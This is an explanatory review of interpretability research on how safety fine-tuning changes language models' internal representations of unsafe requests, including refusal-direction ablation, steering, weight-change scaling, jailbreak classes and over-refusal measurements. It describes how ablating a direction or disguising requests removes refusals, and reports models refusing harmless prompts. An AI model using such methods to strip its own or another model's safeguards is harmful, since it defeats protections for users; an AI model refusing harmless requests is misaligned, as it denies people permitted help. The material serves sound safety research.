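# Changing refusals by intervening on how safety-trained language models represent unsafe inputs

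## Safety training, refusals and what an intervention can test

Most companies that release large language models put them through safety fine-tuning, a late stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and still answer others. A chat model asked for bomb-making instructions, for example, will usually reply that it cannot help. This training also changes the model internally. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) found that the numbers a model computes for unsafe inputs, meaning requests it should refuse, form a cluster separate from the numbers it computes for safe ones.

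Researchers disagree about how much of the refusal this separation explains. It might cause the refusal or only accompany it. If it causes the refusal, developers have something inside the model to monitor and strengthen, and a jailbreak (a prompt worded so that a safety-trained model answers a request it would normally refuse) may succeed because the model represents it in the cluster for safe inputs. To test whether the separation causes refusals, researchers change the model's weights or internal numbers directly and count how often it still refuses.

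### From a prompt to a reply

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. Researchers call the vector that is updated from layer to layer at each token the residual stream, because every layer takes it as input and adds its output to it.

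Each layer makes two additions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write them as follows, with xᵢ for the residual stream at token i:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Refusal depends on this information because a single word rarely shows whether a request is harmful. The word "design", for example, can appear in a harmless request ("design a bicycle") or a harmful one ("design a bomb"). The MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, then transforms each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

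Training sets a model's weights, which stay fixed while the model runs, but activations vary with the prompt. Some experiments in this field edit weights and others edit activations, and the two kinds of edit support different conclusions.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. So a refusal starts as a high probability on the first words of an apology. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measure how close a model is to refusing by the gap between the logits of the most likely refusal token and the most likely compliance token.

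*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, shows that the residual stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything earlier components have added. This makes experiments easier, because an experimenter can add or subtract one contribution and let the rest of the computation run as usual.

### What safety training rewards

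Training has three broad stages: pre-training, instruction tuning and safety fine-tuning. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to follow requests of any kind, including harmful ones.

The simplest form of safety training is supervised. Developers collect unsafe requests paired with refusals and safe requests paired with helpful answers, then adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. If ℓ(y) is the loss on an answer y, which falls as y becomes more probable under the model, and y⁺ is the preferred answer, then supervised safety tuning minimises ℓ(y⁺).

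Preference training adds a second, worse answer y⁻ to each request. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, the instruction-tuned model serves as a fixed reference with loss ℓ₀. In the form that Jain and colleagues give, training maximises

log σ( β[ℓ₀(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁺)] − γ[ℓ₀(y⁻) − ℓ(y⁻)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β and γ are constants. The first bracket grows as the preferred answer becomes more probable than it was under the reference model. The second grows as the worse answer does, and it counts against the total. Jain and colleagues also study unlearning, which drops the reference model and minimises ℓ(y⁺) − γℓ(y⁻).

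All three objectives score the words of the answer and have no term for activations, so none of them directly trains the model to separate unsafe inputs from safe ones internally. The separation arises anyway, which suggests that refusals may depend on it, but training could in principle have produced both without that dependence.

### A chain with three links

The hypothesis is that safety training changes the model's weights, the new weights change how the model represents unsafe inputs, and the changed representation makes the model refuse. This is a claim of mediation, meaning that a cause acts through an intermediate step.

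The first link needs no experiment, because the weight change, ΔW, is the weights after safety fine-tuning minus the weights before it. The other two links are uncertain, because the new weights might cause refusal in some other way.

Activations for harmful and harmless prompts can form two clean clusters on a plot without causing the model to refuse. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its running example. Suppose the activations h at some layer predict refusal very well, so that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). The same correlation would appear if an earlier layer encoded another concept that influenced both h and the refusal. For example, harmful prompts in a test set mention weapons and drugs more often than harmless ones do, so the clusters may reflect topic. In a late layer, the activations may differ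 because they already encode the wording of the apology, in which case the refusal is shaping the clusters.

An intervention instead tests how refusal changes when the experimenter sets a layer's activations, h, to a chosen value h̃ and leaves the rest of the computation alone. Joshi and colleagues write this as p(refusal | do(h := h̃)). If refusals change, the activations at that layer influence refusal under the conditions of the test. A third and harder kind of question concerns a single case, such as whether a given change would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that succeeded, and average effects over many prompts do not answer it.

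### Four interventions

The experiments use four tools.

- Scaling a weight change means adding a multiple of ΔW to the weights from before safety fine-tuning: W′ = W + αΔW.
- Steering means adding a scaled vector v to an activation while the model runs: h′ = h + αv.
- Ablation means removing an activation's component along a direction r of length one: h′ = h − (r·h)r.
- Activation patching means replacing an activation with the one that a different run, or a different model, computed at the same place: h′ = h(other run).

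Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands, (3, 4), and the direction is (1, 0). Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and with α = −2 it gives (1, 4). Ablation gives (0, 4). Patching in (−1, 6) from another run replaces the whole activation, including information unrelated to refusal. A cruder form of ablation overwrites a component's whole output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, think the average is slightly better grounded, since zero has no special meaning in the model.

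For weights, α = 0 gives the model before safety fine-tuning and α = 1 gives the model after it. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two, and values above 1 move the weights further in the direction that training moved them.

Steering vectors are usually computed by subtraction. For example, the difference-in-means direction is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean activation on harmless ones.

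To measure the effect of a patch, Nguyen and colleagues run a harmful and a harmless prompt, then copy one layer's activation from the harmless run into the harmful one. They divide the resulting change in the logit gap by the full difference in that gap between the two unpatched runs. A score of 1 means the patch reproduced the full difference, and 0 means it had no effect. Barez and colleagues caution that such ratios can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and become unstable when the two unpatched runs barely differ.

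Scaling ΔW, the weight change from safety training, can alter everything the weights affect, so a resulting change in refusals doesn't show whether the effect passed through the representation of unsafe inputs or took another route. Steering, ablation and patching within one model leave the weights unchanged and test whether the representation affects refusals. Testing mediation requires a combination, such as keeping the safety-trained weights while restoring the representation from before training, to see whether the refusals disappear.

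### Necessary and sufficient

Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers usually test a weaker form of sufficiency, in which they insert the component into a run that lacks the behaviour, let the rest of the model work normally, and check whether the behaviour appears.

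Arditi and colleagues describe a direction they found in 13 open chat models as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their evidence for necessity is that ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals across 100 harmful instructions. Their evidence for sufficiency is that adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions, including a request for the physical benefits of yoga.

Testing only for necessity or only for sufficiency can mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates, and their argument carries over to refusal. If a model refuses when either of two detectors fires, disabling one changes nothing, so the test for necessity misses both, although each can trigger a refusal by itself. If a model refuses only when both fire, switching on one has no effect, so the test for sufficiency misses them. Real models do contain backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a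 study in which other components replaced about 70% of an ablated component's contribution. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does not matter.

Joshi and colleagues are stricter about the positive results. They hold that patching shows only that changing a component is one sufficient way to change a behaviour. Showing that the component is necessary for a given prompt supports a claim about that prompt alone, and calling it *the* mechanism would also require ruling out alternatives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends combining patching with ablation, held-out prompts and control patches of unrelated activations. Controls matter a great deal for refusal because a large enough edit to almost any activation will stop a model from producing a fluent refusal.

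### What "toward the safe cluster" means

The name "safe cluster" can mislead, because it refers to the region of activation space that holds inputs the model treats as safe and answers. If the separation between the clusters causes refusal, moving an unsafe input toward the safe cluster makes the model treat it as safe and refuse less. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues found that the activations of successful jailbreaks closely resemble those of safe inputs.

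The protective intervention moves activations the opposite way, toward the unsafe cluster, where the model refuses more. However, the same push can also make the model refuse a harmless question. In the steering formula, where v is the difference-in-means direction, positive α moves an activation toward the unsafe cluster and negative α moves it toward the safe one.

### Measuring the result

The simplest measure is a phrase-based refusal rate. A program searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a match as a refusal. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases and counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of them and is at least ten characters long. This method errs in both directions, because a model can apologise and then comply, or decline in words that are not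 on the list. Nonsense also counts as compliance if it is long enough. A yes-or-no match can't record a partial refusal, so *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a judge that grades replies on five levels, from a direct answer to a complete shutdown of the conversation.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A second language model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, usually judges whether each answer is harmful based on its content, so nonsense no longer counts as a successful attack.

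A model that refused every request would get a perfect score of 0% on that measure, so researchers also count over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They often use XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The harm judge cannot measure over-refusal, because a needless refusal contains nothing harmful. When Nguyen and colleagues used it for this purpose on a supervised version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, it gave an over-refusal rate of 0.0%, while phrase matching gave 36.0%. On the untrained base model, the judge gave 3.2% and phrase matching gave 0.4%, probably because base models do not refuse in stock phrases.

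The last measure is general ability, commonly the share of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. It detects interventions that break the model. When Nguyen and colleagues steered a supervised Llama-3.1-8B toward refusal, its accuracy on 200 MMLU questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and to 0.0% at twice the strength. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the steered model had stopped giving usable answers. A low attack success rate from a model in that state would not be evidence of refusal.

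Their results for three ways of training Gemma-2-9B show how far the measures can diverge.

| Training method | ASR, WildJailbreak (%) | ASR, StrongREJECT (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | MMLU accuracy, range under steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 53–55 |
| Supervised, with written reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 40–44 |
| Preference (ORPO) | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 45–47 |

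WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful prompts, many of them disguised. ORPO is a form of preference training that needs no reference model. Preference training does best against attacks, reasoning does best on over-refusal, and plain supervision does best on ability. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the preference run used 11,179 training prompts and the supervised run used 20,000.

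Small differences also call for caution because they can occur without any intervention. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same preference-trained Gemma twice under matched conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) switched from refusal to compliance.

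## How safety fine-tuning separates unsafe inputs from safe ones

Jain and colleagues give the fullest account of how this separation arises. They worked mostly with a very small transformer and an artificial language, in which they could decide exactly what counted as unsafe, and then repeated some of the measurements on Llama models. In their conference slides, they describe the artificial setting as a way to generate plausible hypotheses and say they verified only some of their claims on Llama.

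### A language in which context makes a request unsafe

A request such as "design a bicycle" has an operator, the task (design), and an operand, the thing the task applies to (bicycle). In the artificial language, the operand is a string of 15 to 25 symbols generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, which starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with others according to fixed probabilities until none can be replaced. An operator is a one-to-one code that substitutes one symbol for another. Each prompt contains two operators, and the correct answer is the result of applying both to the operand.

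Jain and colleagues divided the grammar's branches into two groups and chose which of the ten operators in the safety training data make a request unsafe for each group. Two operators are unsafe with both groups, two are safe with both, and six are unsafe with only one. For most requests, the model therefore has to use both the operator and the operand to tell whether the request is safe.

The correct answer to an unsafe request is a repeated null token that stands for refusal. This imitates the narrow range of phrases that chat models use to refuse. It also gives every unsafe request the same answer, which complicates some of the results below.

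The model has about 3 million parameters, so Llama-2 7B is more than 2,000 times larger. It has six layers and a residual stream of 192 numbers, which each MLP expands to 768 and compresses back to 192. After 100,000 steps of combined pre-training and instruction tuning, the model went through 10,000 steps of safety fine-tuning by one of three methods: supervised training, DPO or unlearning. Jain and colleagues ran each method at two learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. All six models got at least 98.6% of output tokens right on safe requests and at least 99.6% on unsafe ones. The models therefore differ little in how often they refuse plain unsafe requests, and differ more in their activations and in how well they resist jailbreaks.

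### Measuring the clusters

To measure how far the two kinds of input sit apart, Jain and colleagues define

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_U‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_S‖

where a(x) is the MLP activation for input x at some layer, averaged over the positions from which the model writes its answer. μ_U is the mean of these activations over unsafe inputs, μ_S is the mean over safe inputs, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. An input closer to the safe mean has a positive τ, and one closer to the unsafe mean has a negative τ. The separation at a layer is the average τ of safe inputs minus the average τ of unsafe inputs.

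Separation was largest in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more than supervised training did, and DPO separated them more at the higher learning rate than at the lower one. Since τ is in raw units of distance, it would also grow if all activations became larger. The Fisher criterion accounts for this by dividing the gap between the clusters by the spread within them, and it also rose. K-means, a standard algorithm that groups points without using labels, also recovered the safe and unsafe groups in the later layers.

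Safety training also changed the shape of the unsafe cluster. The singular values of a cluster's covariance matrix measure how much its points spread along different perpendicular directions. After DPO at the higher learning rate, the largest value made up about 62% of the total for unsafe inputs and 12% for safe ones. Most of the variation among unsafe inputs was now along one direction, while the safe cluster kept roughly its original shape.

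Some of this clustering may arise because the model's answer to every unsafe input here is the same null token. If late activations already encode the coming answer, unsafe inputs would cluster to some extent however the model came to refuse them.

### Clusters in larger models

For the Llama tests, Jain and colleagues wrote about 50 prompts by hand and used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe ones, all short phrases such as "compose music" and "steal money". The chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B separated the two sets, but the pretrained Llama-2 7B did not separate the same prompts, so vocabulary alone probably does not explain the separation. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training, however, because the chat models also went through instruction tuning and Meta did not release a Llama-2 model with instruction tuning only.

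Other groups have since found a similar effect. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) measured the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as two distributions overlap less, between harmful and safe prompts in a Qwen-7B base model and in versions that had gone through alignment training. The distance was larger in every aligned version than in the base model. The amount of separation again depended on the training method, and training on answers the model had just generated produced less of it than supervised training on existing answers.

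In Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models, the clusters overlapped heavily before safety tuning. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports silhouette scores of 0.120 for the 8B model and 0.140 for the 32B model at that stage. The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one, on a scale from −1 to 1, where values near zero indicate overlap. Two methods of safety tuning then increased the distance from the harmful cluster.

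*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) used 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts to find safe and unsafe regions in the last layer of Llama-3 8B Instruct, then pushed the regions further apart with additional training. Because that training acts directly on the activations and was designed to separate them, the extra separation is weak evidence about methods that score only the words of an answer.

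The main evidence against this separation comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They took activations for 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections, found the directions along which each set's activations were strongest, and measured how much those directions overlapped. All the sets overlapped more than chance would predict. In some cases a harmful set overlapped more with the maths prompts than with the other harmful set. They conclude that models have no distinct region for unsafe inputs and that safety is not linearly separable.

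The measurement does not support a conclusion that strong, because overlap between directions does not measure the distance between means. Suppose one cluster lies around (5, 0) and another around (−5, 0). The strongest direction is the same for both, so their overlap is 1, the maximum, yet a straight line separates them perfectly. Both sets of results can be right, because safe and unsafe inputs may lie along largely the same directions and still have means that are far apart.

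### What the weight change writes, and for which inputs

To find out what drives the clusters, Jain and colleagues examined ΔW, the weight change, mostly in the first MLP matrix of the last two layers. Any matrix breaks down into pairs of directions, each with a strength:

ΔW a = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

Here a is the activation entering the matrix, and vᵢ · a measures how much of a lies along the input direction vᵢ. The matrix writes the result along the output direction uᵢ with strength σᵢ. This makes it possible to measure where ΔW writes separately from which inputs it responds to.

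On the output side, the vectors that the old weights W can produce form their column space. The directions perpendicular to all of these vectors form the left null space, or the null space of Wᵀ. Jain and colleagues measured the sine of the angle between each uᵢ and the column space of W. A sine of 1 means that ΔW writes in a direction the old weights could not produce, and 0 means that they could already produce it. The sines were high for the safety-trained models, and higher than for a baseline model that had received further ordinary instruction tuning instead.

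The scores have to be compared with the baseline because the shape of the matrix makes them fairly high anyway. The first MLP matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so the old weights can reach at most a quarter of the output dimensions, and a direction chosen at random would score about 0.87 (the square root of three-quarters). Only the excess over the baseline is evidence. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in the second MLP matrix, which turns 768 numbers into 192 and could in principle reach every output direction. There, "null space" must mean the directions in which the old weights produce only weak output, since the method ignores whatever accounts for the last 1% of a matrix's squared strength.

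On the input side, ΔW responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, as measured by σᵢ(vᵢ · a). The difference was largest for DPO and at the higher learning rate.

Jain and colleagues summarise these results by saying that safety training aligns unsafe inputs with the null space of the weights. An unsafe input still produces the output it had under the old weights, and ΔW adds a component to that output in a new direction. The term "null space" could suggest that the model maps unsafe inputs to zero, because the ordinary null space of a matrix is the set of inputs it sends to zero, but the result here is about the direction added to the output.

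*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same term for a constraint on inputs. The method requires ΔW K = 0, where the columns of K are activations from general reasoning data, so that safety training does not change the matrix's output on such data.

### A worked example

Let x stand for the safe content of an input and y for the unsafe content. Suppose the old weights send (x, y) to (x, y, 0), so their third output is always 0. If safety training yields a ΔW that adds 2y to the third output, the new weights send (x, y) to (x, y, 2y).

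| Input | Old output | ΔW adds | New output | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | +2.45 |
| Unsafe (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | −2.45 |
| Disguised (0.995, 0.1) | (0.995, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.2) | (0.995, 0.1, 0.2) | +2.02 |

The safe output stays the same, while the unsafe output changes from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 2), so the distance between them grows from 1.41 to 2.45.

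The disguised input is unsafe, but most of it looks like safe content. To get its τ, take the safe output (1, 0, 0) and the unsafe output (0, 1, 2) as the two means:

- Distance to the unsafe mean: √(0.995² + 0.9² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.245
- Distance to the safe mean: √(0.005² + 0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.224
- τ ≈ 2.245 − 0.224 ≈ +2.02

The disguised input counts as safe by this measure because ΔW responds only to y, and the input contains little of it. If a later layer triggered refusal whenever the third number exceeded 1, the model would refuse the unsafe input and answer the disguised one. But τ would be the same even if no later layer used the third number.

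### From one matrix to the whole model

A real model passes the output of each MLP through more layers, which could cancel or amplify the change. Jain and colleagues therefore compared the directions that activations occupy before and after safety training. The angle between the old and new directions grew with depth for unsafe inputs, but not in the same way for safe ones. In Llama-2 7B, the angle was also larger for unsafe inputs, but this comparison was again between the pretrained and chat models, so it included the effects of instruction tuning.

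*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) estimates the same quantity more directly. It fits the linear map, plus a constant, that best predicts each activation after safety training from its value before training, and calls the result the safety residual space. The strongest directions of that map describe the net shift without requiring analysis of individual weight matrices, but they omit any nonlinear part of the shift.

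Evidence on ΔW itself is more mixed in larger models. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou et al., 2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. It measured the similarity between the main input directions of ΔW and those of the original weights, which was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

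The figure for full fine-tuning can be consistent with the artificial-language results, which also came from ordinary fine-tuning, because Mou and colleagues compared input directions, while the null-space finding concerns output directions. In the worked example, the old weights and ΔW both respond to y, so they overlap completely on the input side but not at all on the output side.

Mou and colleagues' results on ability are clearer evidence that ΔW can also affect safe inputs. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on refusals only, full fine-tuning cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 18.3% to 0.05%, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 54.5% to 9.3%, and models trained this way often refused harmless requests. LoRA cut the attack success rate to 0.45% and left MMLU accuracy at 53.5%. It also moved activations less than full fine-tuning on benign prompts and more on jailbreaks,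 which is closer to the selective change in the small model. The small model probably kept its abilities partly because its safety data included safe requests with proper answers.

Ponkshe and colleagues question whether the strongest directions of ΔW are particularly related to safety. They took alignment- or safety-tuned models and trained them further on either maths problems or harmful answers. Then they kept only the part of each new update that lay along the strongest directions of the earlier one. This part increased both maths performance and harmfulness more than an equally large part along random directions did. Removing the same directions from an update trained on a mixture of maths and harmful answers lowered both. They infer that any update along these directions has a large effect on behaviour.

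This counts against reading a large model's ΔW as a dedicated safety mechanism. It does not refute the finding that ΔW responds mainly to unsafe inputs, because Ponkshe and colleagues tested what happens when later training reuses the directions. They also measured weight changes from base models, so those changes include much besides refusal. The same is true of the Llama comparison by Jain and colleagues.

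### Sensitivity to small changes

If safety training makes a model give the same answer to all unsafe inputs, small changes to such an input should have little effect on the output. Jain and colleagues tested this with the local Lipschitz constant, which they computed as the length of the gradient of the model's highest logit with respect to the input. It measures how quickly the score of the highest-scoring token changes when the input changes slightly.

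After safety training, this sensitivity rose for safe inputs and fell for unsafe ones, with the largest fall under DPO and unlearning. Jain and colleagues argue that jailbreaks should be harder to construct against models trained by these two methods, but their attack results support this for only one class of jailbreak. A gradient describes the effect of only small changes to an input, and a jailbreak can change a request a great deal.

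### Why successful jailbreaks look safe

The experiments cover three classes of attack. Competing objectives combine an unsafe request with a harmless one, and in the artificial language either the operators or the operands can be mixed. Mismatched generalisation puts an unsafe request into a form absent from the safety training data. Optimised attacks append vectors that an algorithm has tuned to draw out an answer. The results at the higher learning rate, in per cent of output tokens, were as follows.

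| Method | Unsafe: matches null tokens | Unsafe: matches the real answer | Mixed operators | Mixed operands | Mismatched generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.8 | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 99.6 | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 99.9 | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

The two "unsafe" columns score the same kind of input against different targets. A single output could hardly match the null tokens 99.8% of the time and the real answer 51.6% of the time, so Jain and colleagues probably gave the model the earlier tokens of each target and scored only its prediction of the next one, although they do not say so. In that case, the second column measures how readily the model continues an unsafe answer that has already begun.

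The three attack columns also use the real answer as the target, so their baseline is the second column, not zero. Mixing operators raised the supervised model's score from 51.6% to 88.1%, and the DPO model's from 11.8% to 31.5%. Mixed operands and mismatched generalisation scored at least 96% against every method in the table, including the two that had reduced sensitivity most.

Jain and colleagues repeated their measurements on successful jailbreaks. These were less separated from safe inputs than plain unsafe inputs were, and the strongest attacks were the least separated. ΔW hardly responded to jailbreaks, much as with safe inputs. Sensitivity for jailbreaks also moved toward that for safe inputs but did not fully match it. When the researchers increased the strength of optimised attacks in ten steps, separation declined gradually.

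These results fit the worked example well: the jailbreak contains little of what ΔW responds to, so ΔW adds little and the model answers. However, Jain and colleagues looked only at successful attacks, which are inputs the model was going to answer, so the resemblance to safe inputs could be partly a result of compliance. The gradual decline with attack strength doesn't rule this out, because stronger attacks also produce more compliance. Scaling ΔW or changing the activations directly is a better test.

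In larger models, the resemblance also varies between jailbreaks. *HARC* (2026) compared persona framing, semantic rewriting and code obfuscation along separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. As the model wrote its answer, activations for persona framing and semantic rewriting clustered with those for plainly harmful requests. Activations for code obfuscation were weaker along both directions but still distinct from those for benign requests. So a model can produce a harmful answer while its activations remain far from those for benign requests.

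*TERM* (2026) plotted several families of jailbreak at the 12th layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them with four sets of benign prompts. The jailbreaks overlapped with the benign prompts each time but were spread over several regions. The plots use t-SNE, which compresses thousands of dimensions into two and distorts distances, and *TERM* treats the plots as qualitative. If the pattern is real, a single safe mean is too simple to describe where jailbreaks go, and an average τ could hide large differences between them.

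## Scaling the weight change up and down

If the weight change from safety training, ΔW, causes both the separation and the refusals, then adding more or less of it should change both. To test this, researchers compute

W(α) = W_before + αΔW

for several values of α, from 0 (no safety tuning) through 1 (the tuned model) and beyond, and run the model at each one without further training. Moving between 0 and 1 is interpolation, and going past 1 is extrapolation.

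In the worked example, ΔW adds 2 to the third number of the unsafe output. Scaling ΔW by α changes this to 2α, so the distance between the safe and unsafe outputs is √(2 + 4α²). The table also gives the third number for two disguised inputs, whose unsafe content y is 0.4 and 0.1 respectively.

| α | Distance, safe to unsafe | Third number, unsafe (y = 1) | Third number, partly disguised (y = 0.4) | Third number, heavily disguised (y = 0.1) |
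|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 3.32 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Suppose again that a later layer triggers refusal when the third number exceeds 1. Raising α from 1 to 1.5 makes the model refuse the partly disguised input, but the heavily disguised one would need an α above 5. At α = 1.5, the model would also refuse a harmless request that contained 0.4 of the same content, so extrapolation can increase over-refusal.

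### Results in the small model

Jain and colleagues tried ten values of α between 0 and 1.5 in their small transformer. As α grew, the clusters moved further apart, both in raw distance and relative to their spread. Variation among unsafe inputs became more concentrated along one direction. The model also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones.

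For the supervised model, values of α above 1 made jailbreaks less successful with little loss of accuracy on safe requests. Jain and colleagues did not see this in the models trained with DPO or unlearning, although the clusters in those models also kept separating.

Supervised tuning may have gained because it had not changed the model enough at α = 1, where its model still matched the real answers to unsafe requests far more often than the other two did. But DPO and unlearning also had room to improve, since jailbreaks with mixed operands still worked almost every time against both. ΔW hardly responds to successful jailbreaks, so multiplying it by 1.5 may add too little to stop them, as with the heavily disguised input. In any case, pushing plain safe and unsafe inputs further apart did not reliably make a model harder to jailbreak.

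### Combining weight changes from different methods

The three methods started from the same weights, which makes it possible to combine their weight changes. Jain and colleagues did this in two ways. With supervised tuning and unlearning as the pair, the formulas are:

- Moving from one model to the other: W_before + (1 − α)ΔW_sup + αΔW_unl
- Adding one method's change to the other's model: W_before + ΔW_sup + αΔW_unl

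Moving the weights from the supervised model to the unlearning model gradually lowered the success of jailbreaks and kept accuracy on safe requests high. Jain and colleagues infer that the two models lie in the same basin, a region of weight space where the training loss stays low. Adding the unlearning ΔW to the supervised model also reduced jailbreaks without hurting performance on safe requests.

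A weight change learned by one method can work in a model trained by another. This does not show that the two methods teach the same mechanism, because the added ΔW could work through its own mechanism, independently of what supervised tuning had taught the model.

### Refusals between base and chat Llama

All of these behavioural results come from the small model. On Llama-2 7B, Jain and colleagues tried 16 values of α from 0 to 1.5 but reported only the separation between clusters, which grew with α. They again measured ΔW from the pretrained model, so it included the changes from instruction tuning.

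In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured behaviour along the same path. They moved from Llama-2-7B to its chat version in 20 steps and tested each blend on 80 harmful requests, using phrase matching to detect refusals. The attack success rate was far lower for the chat model than for the base model, and it stayed low near the chat model. Separation also changes with α there, so some changes in separation have no visible effect on refusals of plain requests. This may be because the chat model already refuses nearly all of them. Its attack success rate on a longer list of 520 requests was 0.19%.

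The base end of the path is harder to interpret. When Peng and colleagues gave the base model prompts in the chat model's format, it responded to some requests by repeating the safety instructions in the prompt, and the phrase matcher counted these responses as refusals.

They also shifted the weights of four chat models in random directions. Small shifts left refusals intact, but beyond a certain distance refusals dropped abruptly, while general ability declined gradually. They call the region around a model where refusals hold its "safety basin". Since a large enough change in any direction can remove refusals, a test of whether ΔW has a specific effect on them should compare it with random changes of the same size.

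Random weight changes can also make a model look safer. Peng and colleagues found that slightly perturbing the weights greatly reduced the success of jailbreak prompts already built against Llama-2 and Vicuna. An attacker could build prompts that work on several perturbed copies, so the apparent gain may not last. A fair test of extrapolation would therefore use new attacks built against the extrapolated model.

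### Why scaling cannot isolate the clusters

Even if separation and refusals both tracked α perfectly, this would not show that separation causes refusals, because scaling up ΔW strengthens every effect of training at once. For example, training might also make the first words of an apology more probable through a mechanism that doesn't involve the clusters.

The algebra for a single matrix shows what scaling does to activations. If a is the activation entering the matrix, then

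(W_before + αΔW)a = W_before a + α(ΔW a)

so scaling the weight change has the same effect as steering the matrix's output by a vector, ΔW a, that depends on the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives a more general equivalence between weight updates and activation interventions. It is a first-order result, meaning that it is accurate when the changes are small. Scaling the whole model's ΔW makes such a shift at every matrix that training changed and along every direction ΔW writes to. The line between the safe and unsafe means is only one of these directions.

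### Extrapolation in larger models

In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) extrapolated twelve open models with up to 70 billion parameters. For each model, ΔW was the difference in weights between the supervised instruction-tuned version and the version after preference training, and they chose α from values between 1.1 and 1.5. All twelve improved on two tests that use GPT-4 to judge the quality of answers and do not count refusals. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model's length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 baseline rose from 21.2% to 25.7%.

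Their explanation may also apply to the supervised model in the artificial language. If Ω measures how well a model meets the training goal and ε is a small step past α = 1, then

Ω(W(1 + ε)) ≈ Ω(W(1)) + ε ∇Ω · ΔW

The last term is positive when Ω is still rising in the direction that training moved the weights. Extrapolation then improves Ω beyond the level reached in training.

Extrapolation also exaggerates side effects of training. In one of Zheng and colleagues' models, a small step past α = 1 made answers much longer, probably because people and models that rate answers tend to prefer long ones. Answers got worse when Zheng and colleagues extrapolated the difference between a base Mistral model and its instruction-tuned version. The Llama-2 experiment may have the same problem, since its ΔW also spans instruction tuning.

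Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, extrapolated only the strongest output directions of ΔW. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on 65,600 preference examples, which brought its attack success rate to 0% on 100 harmful requests. The rate stayed at 0% when they kept only the top six directions of each matrix's ΔW. They then added 1.25 times the part of ΔW along those six directions to the trained model, so α was 2.25 along them and 1 along the rest.

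Since the model already had a 0% attack success rate, Perin and colleagues tested whether its safety survived further fine-tuning on other data.

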